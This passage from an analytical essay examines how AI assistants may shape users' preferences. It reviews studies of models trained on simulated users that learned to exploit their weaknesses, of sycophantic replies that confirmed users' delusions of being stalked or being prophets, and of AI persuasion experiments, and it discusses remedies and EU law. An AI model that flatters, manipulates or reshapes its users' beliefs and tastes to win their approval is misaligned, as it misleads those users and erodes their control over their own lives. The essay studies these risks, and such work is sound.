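These experiments didn't reproduce the change in Ines's tastes. The models mostly learned to exploit weaknesses that the imaginary users already had, in conversations of only one or two exchanges. When the researchers optimised over up to ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly.

Later evidence comes from systems with real users. Anderson and colleagues note that OpenAI withdrew overly flattering updates, which suggests that training for short-term approval can distort a commercial model too. They also cite work from 2026 by Cheng and colleagues, who found that flattering models made people more dependent on them and less inclined to help others. This is closer to changing what people want, but it doesn't show that any company's training taught a model to raise satisfaction by changing people's preferences.

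### What 1.5 million conversations contain

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from a week in December 2025 to find out how often they could undermine people's control over their own lives. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The researchers used AI models to classify the conversations, partly to protect users' privacy. On a test set, over 95 percent of the models' ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, although this counts "moderate" as agreeing with "severe".

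The study defines a conversation as disempowering if it makes someone's beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less authentic or their actions less in line with their values. Because a conversation rarely reveals a person's values, the study mainly measures the potential for disempowerment, of which it distinguishes three kinds.

- Reality distortion potential is the risk that a user will come to believe something false. In severe cases, Claude told people that they were right about being stalked by coordinated networks, or that they really were prophets.
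- Value judgement distortion potential arises when users hand moral judgements to the assistant. For example, they might repeatedly ask whether a partner is abusive and accept the verdict without thinking it through.
- Action distortion potential arises when users hand over actions that ought to express their values, such as by sending romantic messages that Claude has written word for word.

Severe reality distortion potential was the most common severe form, appearing in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. That is rare, but at the same rate a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations each day. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential of some form appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5 percent of those about health, but in less than 1 percent of those about software.

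Claude seldom caused the problem by making things up. More often it agreed emphatically with something the user already suspected, and the user then asked for more confirmation and built on it. Because each encouraged the other, it would be misleading to call these users passive victims of a persuasive machine.

The potential for harm isn't proof of harm, either. Sharma and colleagues compare this potential to a doctor's potential to mislead a patient, since the doctor controls both the medicines and much of what the patient knows. Most doctors don't abuse this position. Suppose Ana asks Claude to write her resignation letter, her letter to the landowner and a difficult reply to Marta, and sends all three unchanged. A classifier might well flag the conversation for action distortion potential, even if each letter says exactly what she means.

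The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048 percent of conversations, users had apparently adopted false beliefs and acted on them, and in 0.018 percent, users had acted against their own values. Some in the second group had sent messages that Claude drafted and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no clear case of a distorted value judgement. These figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets taking Claude's advice may never come back to say so.

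The study examined each conversation separately, so it couldn't detect a slow change in anyone's tastes over several months. It is better evidence about the conditions in which such a change might occur than about how often it occurs.

### Do people approve of being disempowered?

Sharma and colleagues also examined over 500,000 other conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs up than average. A developer who trained a model directly on these ratings might therefore encourage the behaviour.

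People may simply like flattery, but some may really want to defer to the assistant, as the researchers acknowledge. People in the experiment with electric shocks willingly gave control to a faster partner. Someone exhausted by a long quarrel with her brother may have good reason to let an assistant choose her words. If she knows what she is delegating and can take it back, her approval is a reason to help her.

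We can't tell from the ratings which explanation is right, because we don't know how the same users would have rated a less compliant reply, and people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't. Conversations with signs of actual harm to someone's actions or value judgements got lower ratings than average, but this is partly because regret was one of the signs the researchers used to identify harm. When users had apparently come to believe something false, ratings were above average, presumably because those users didn't know they had been misled. Approval may therefore be reasonable evidence that people like delegating a task, but it is very poor evidence that their beliefs are true.

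Instead of training on raw approval, developers can use a preference model, a program that scores replies during training, to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. Sharma and colleagues tested one such model from Anthropic on 360 invented conversations designed to tempt Claude into disempowering the user. Choosing the replies that the model scored highest made disempowering answers neither much more nor much less common.

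Disempowerment potential also became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. The models changed over that period, but so did the topics people discussed and possibly the kind of people who left ratings. The researchers couldn't separate the effects of these changes.

### How strongly can an AI system change someone's mind?

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how much influence an AI system has when it is trying to persuade, which the conversations on Claude.ai don't show. Their paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first, British participants rated their agreement with a political policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and then rated their agreement again. The median discussion lasted 14 minutes.

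The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They had helped choose the topics, had done about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. On average they moved people 8.3 points further towards the policy than a chat about a neutral topic did. The AI models moved people 4.6 points more than that.

In a later experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by about 21 pence.

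The AI models seem to have won by supplying more information. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human typing speed and message length, this fell to about 12, and their advantage over the debaters disappeared. Giving people relevant facts is normally persuasion, not manipulation, but participants mostly could not tell which claims were true. Whether they felt that the AI model or person had lied to them was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false.

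When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the opinion experiments five to ten months later, the AI models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI models nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision.

These results show what AI models can do when researchers instruct them to persuade, which may differ from what an ordinary assistant does by accident. An opinion about a policy also differs from a wish about how to live. One conversation is a poor model of daily use of an assistant, because repeated influence might accumulate, or people might get used to it and stop listening. As Akbulut and colleagues point out, there is still little evidence about how different ways of personalising a language model affect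 its users, and some earlier studies covered only short periods.

### What the European Union prohibits

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned some kinds of influence. One ban covers AI systems whose subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to decide something they otherwise wouldn't have. Another covers systems that distort people's behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities due to their age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

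Both bans can apply whether distorting behaviour is the system's objective or only its effect. This matters because training can produce effects that nobody wanted. Lawyers may still disagree about when a technique that emerged from training is "purposefully" manipulative.

A chatbot that learned to encourage drug abuse in its most suggestible users could well fall under Article 5. The assistant that gave Ines a taste for gossip probably wouldn't, because it didn't deceive her and reading gossip isn't a significant harm. So the law prohibits some harmful ways of influencing people, but it doesn't give them a general right to keep their tastes as they were. That seems sensible, since a law against changing people's tastes would also apply to good teachers. But it leaves most preference shaping to other remedies.

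### Comparing the remedies

One remedy is to penalise a system for changing people. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how much a system may shift someone's preferences in total and in any single step. It measures the shift against how they would have developed under a baseline, such as a simpler system. As a rough illustration, suppose Ines's assistant may raise her score for gossip by no more than 2 points. The score could then rise only from 2 to 4, still below the 6 she gives natural history, so the assistant would gain nothing by pushing gossip.

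The baseline is hard to choose and measure because nobody can observe what Ines would have liked without the assistant. A developer with many users could estimate this for groups by giving some users a plainer version and comparing how their tastes develop. But a limit on change would restrict Omar's discovery of opera as much as Ines's gossip habit, and it could also leave people worse off in general. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) found in simulations that tying an AI system more closely to people's past preferences made the simulated population worse off, although quickly updating the system's model of those people might offset some of the loss. Such a limit works best if exceeding it prompts developers to investigate rather than automatically blocking the change.

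Another remedy is to ask people later whether they are glad of what happened. This could catch advice that seemed helpful at the time but turned out badly, which is part of Anderson and colleagues' case for training on later outcomes such as reduced regret. But Ines doesn't regret the gossip on day ten, because she now loves it. A system trained to reduce regret could succeed by changing people's preferences so that they don't regret the outcome.

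It would be better for the assistant to ask Ines both before and after her taste changes. On the first evening, it could tell her that people who read this gossip often get hooked, and ask whether she would like to try it. It could ask again after she had spent a week without it. If she said yes both times, there would be good reason to consider the new taste her own. Her approval would count for much less if she gave it only after the change.

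*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) draws a related distinction between legitimate changes of preference, which an AI system should follow, and illegitimate ones, which it might ignore. If someone's moral view changes because she has thought about it more carefully, the newer view should count. If it changes because she has stopped considering all the information in front of her, the older view may be a better guide. To apply this distinction, a developer has to know why she changed her mind, which may not be clear from her answers alone.

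Disclosure would help people notice influence and judge it for themselves. Labelling messages as written by AI probably isn't enough, since Hackenburg and colleagues report that such labels haven't been found to make the messages less persuasive. These labels tell readers who wrote a message but not what it is for, so a notice that the assistant earns a commission on the products it recommends would be more useful. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually teaches people to want what suits its own aims and then appears to serve their wishes. This is a possibility, not a measured effect, but it shows why a company's interests are among the most important things to disclose.

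Users could also control how much an assistant adapts to them. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) recommends letting people adjust how far it follows their views and giving them access to a version that isn't personalised. This respects both people who want to defer and people who don't. But the person who controls the setting is the one the assistant has changed, so by day ten Ines would see no reason to turn the gossip off.

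User control therefore works best if people can use it before they change. Ines could tell the assistant at the start which of her habits she wants to keep and which she would like it to challenge, and revise these instructions whenever she likes. Developers could show her from time to time how her reading has changed since she began. These measures leave her free to become someone who loves gossip, but make her more likely to notice the change and be able to object.

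### How close is this to Brave New World?

Like Mond in Huxley's novel, a developer whose system had shaped people's tastes could truthfully say that they get what they want. In both cases, the people's satisfaction is real but can't show whether the shaping was good for them, which is the similarity that matters most for measuring well-being. The motives can also be similar, since the World State shaped some tastes to keep its factories busy, and a company might profit from users whose new tastes require more of its product.

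However, the World State starts conditioning people before birth, whereas most people who use AI assistants today had tastes of their own before they started. Ines or a researcher can compare what she enjoys now with what she enjoyed before. Lenina can't make that comparison, because she has no earlier self who wanted something different. A child who grew up with an AI companion would be somewhat closer to Lenina's position. An AI assistant's influence is also much weaker than the World State's. A Delta's conditioning lasts for life, while a conversation with one of the most persuasive AI models leaves an opinion shifted by about two points several months later.

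Ten controllers decide what everyone in the World State will want, whereas AI companies compete without a central plan, and their assistants may pull people in different directions. Competition is only a partial safeguard, because if the companies all train their systems to win short-term approval, they could change people in similar ways without agreeing to. A few companies also supply assistants to hundreds of millions of people, so a small change to one model can affect more people than most governments rule.

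People can stop using an AI assistant, whereas in the novel even the dissenters leave only when the Controllers exile them. Being able to leave protects people who dislike how they are treated, such as a user who is tired of flattery, but it does much less for people who have come to like that treatment. Bernard and Helmholtz are discontented because their conditioning didn't fully work, and most of the other citizens wouldn't leave even if they were allowed to.

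An AI system may also shape preferences without anyone intending it. Mond knows exactly how his citizens came to want what they want, and he can be asked to justify it. The developers of Ines's assistant may sincerely believe that she has simply discovered a love of gossip. That makes them less blameworthy than Mond, but it doesn't change what has happened to her, and they have the data to find out whether the assistant shaped her tastes.
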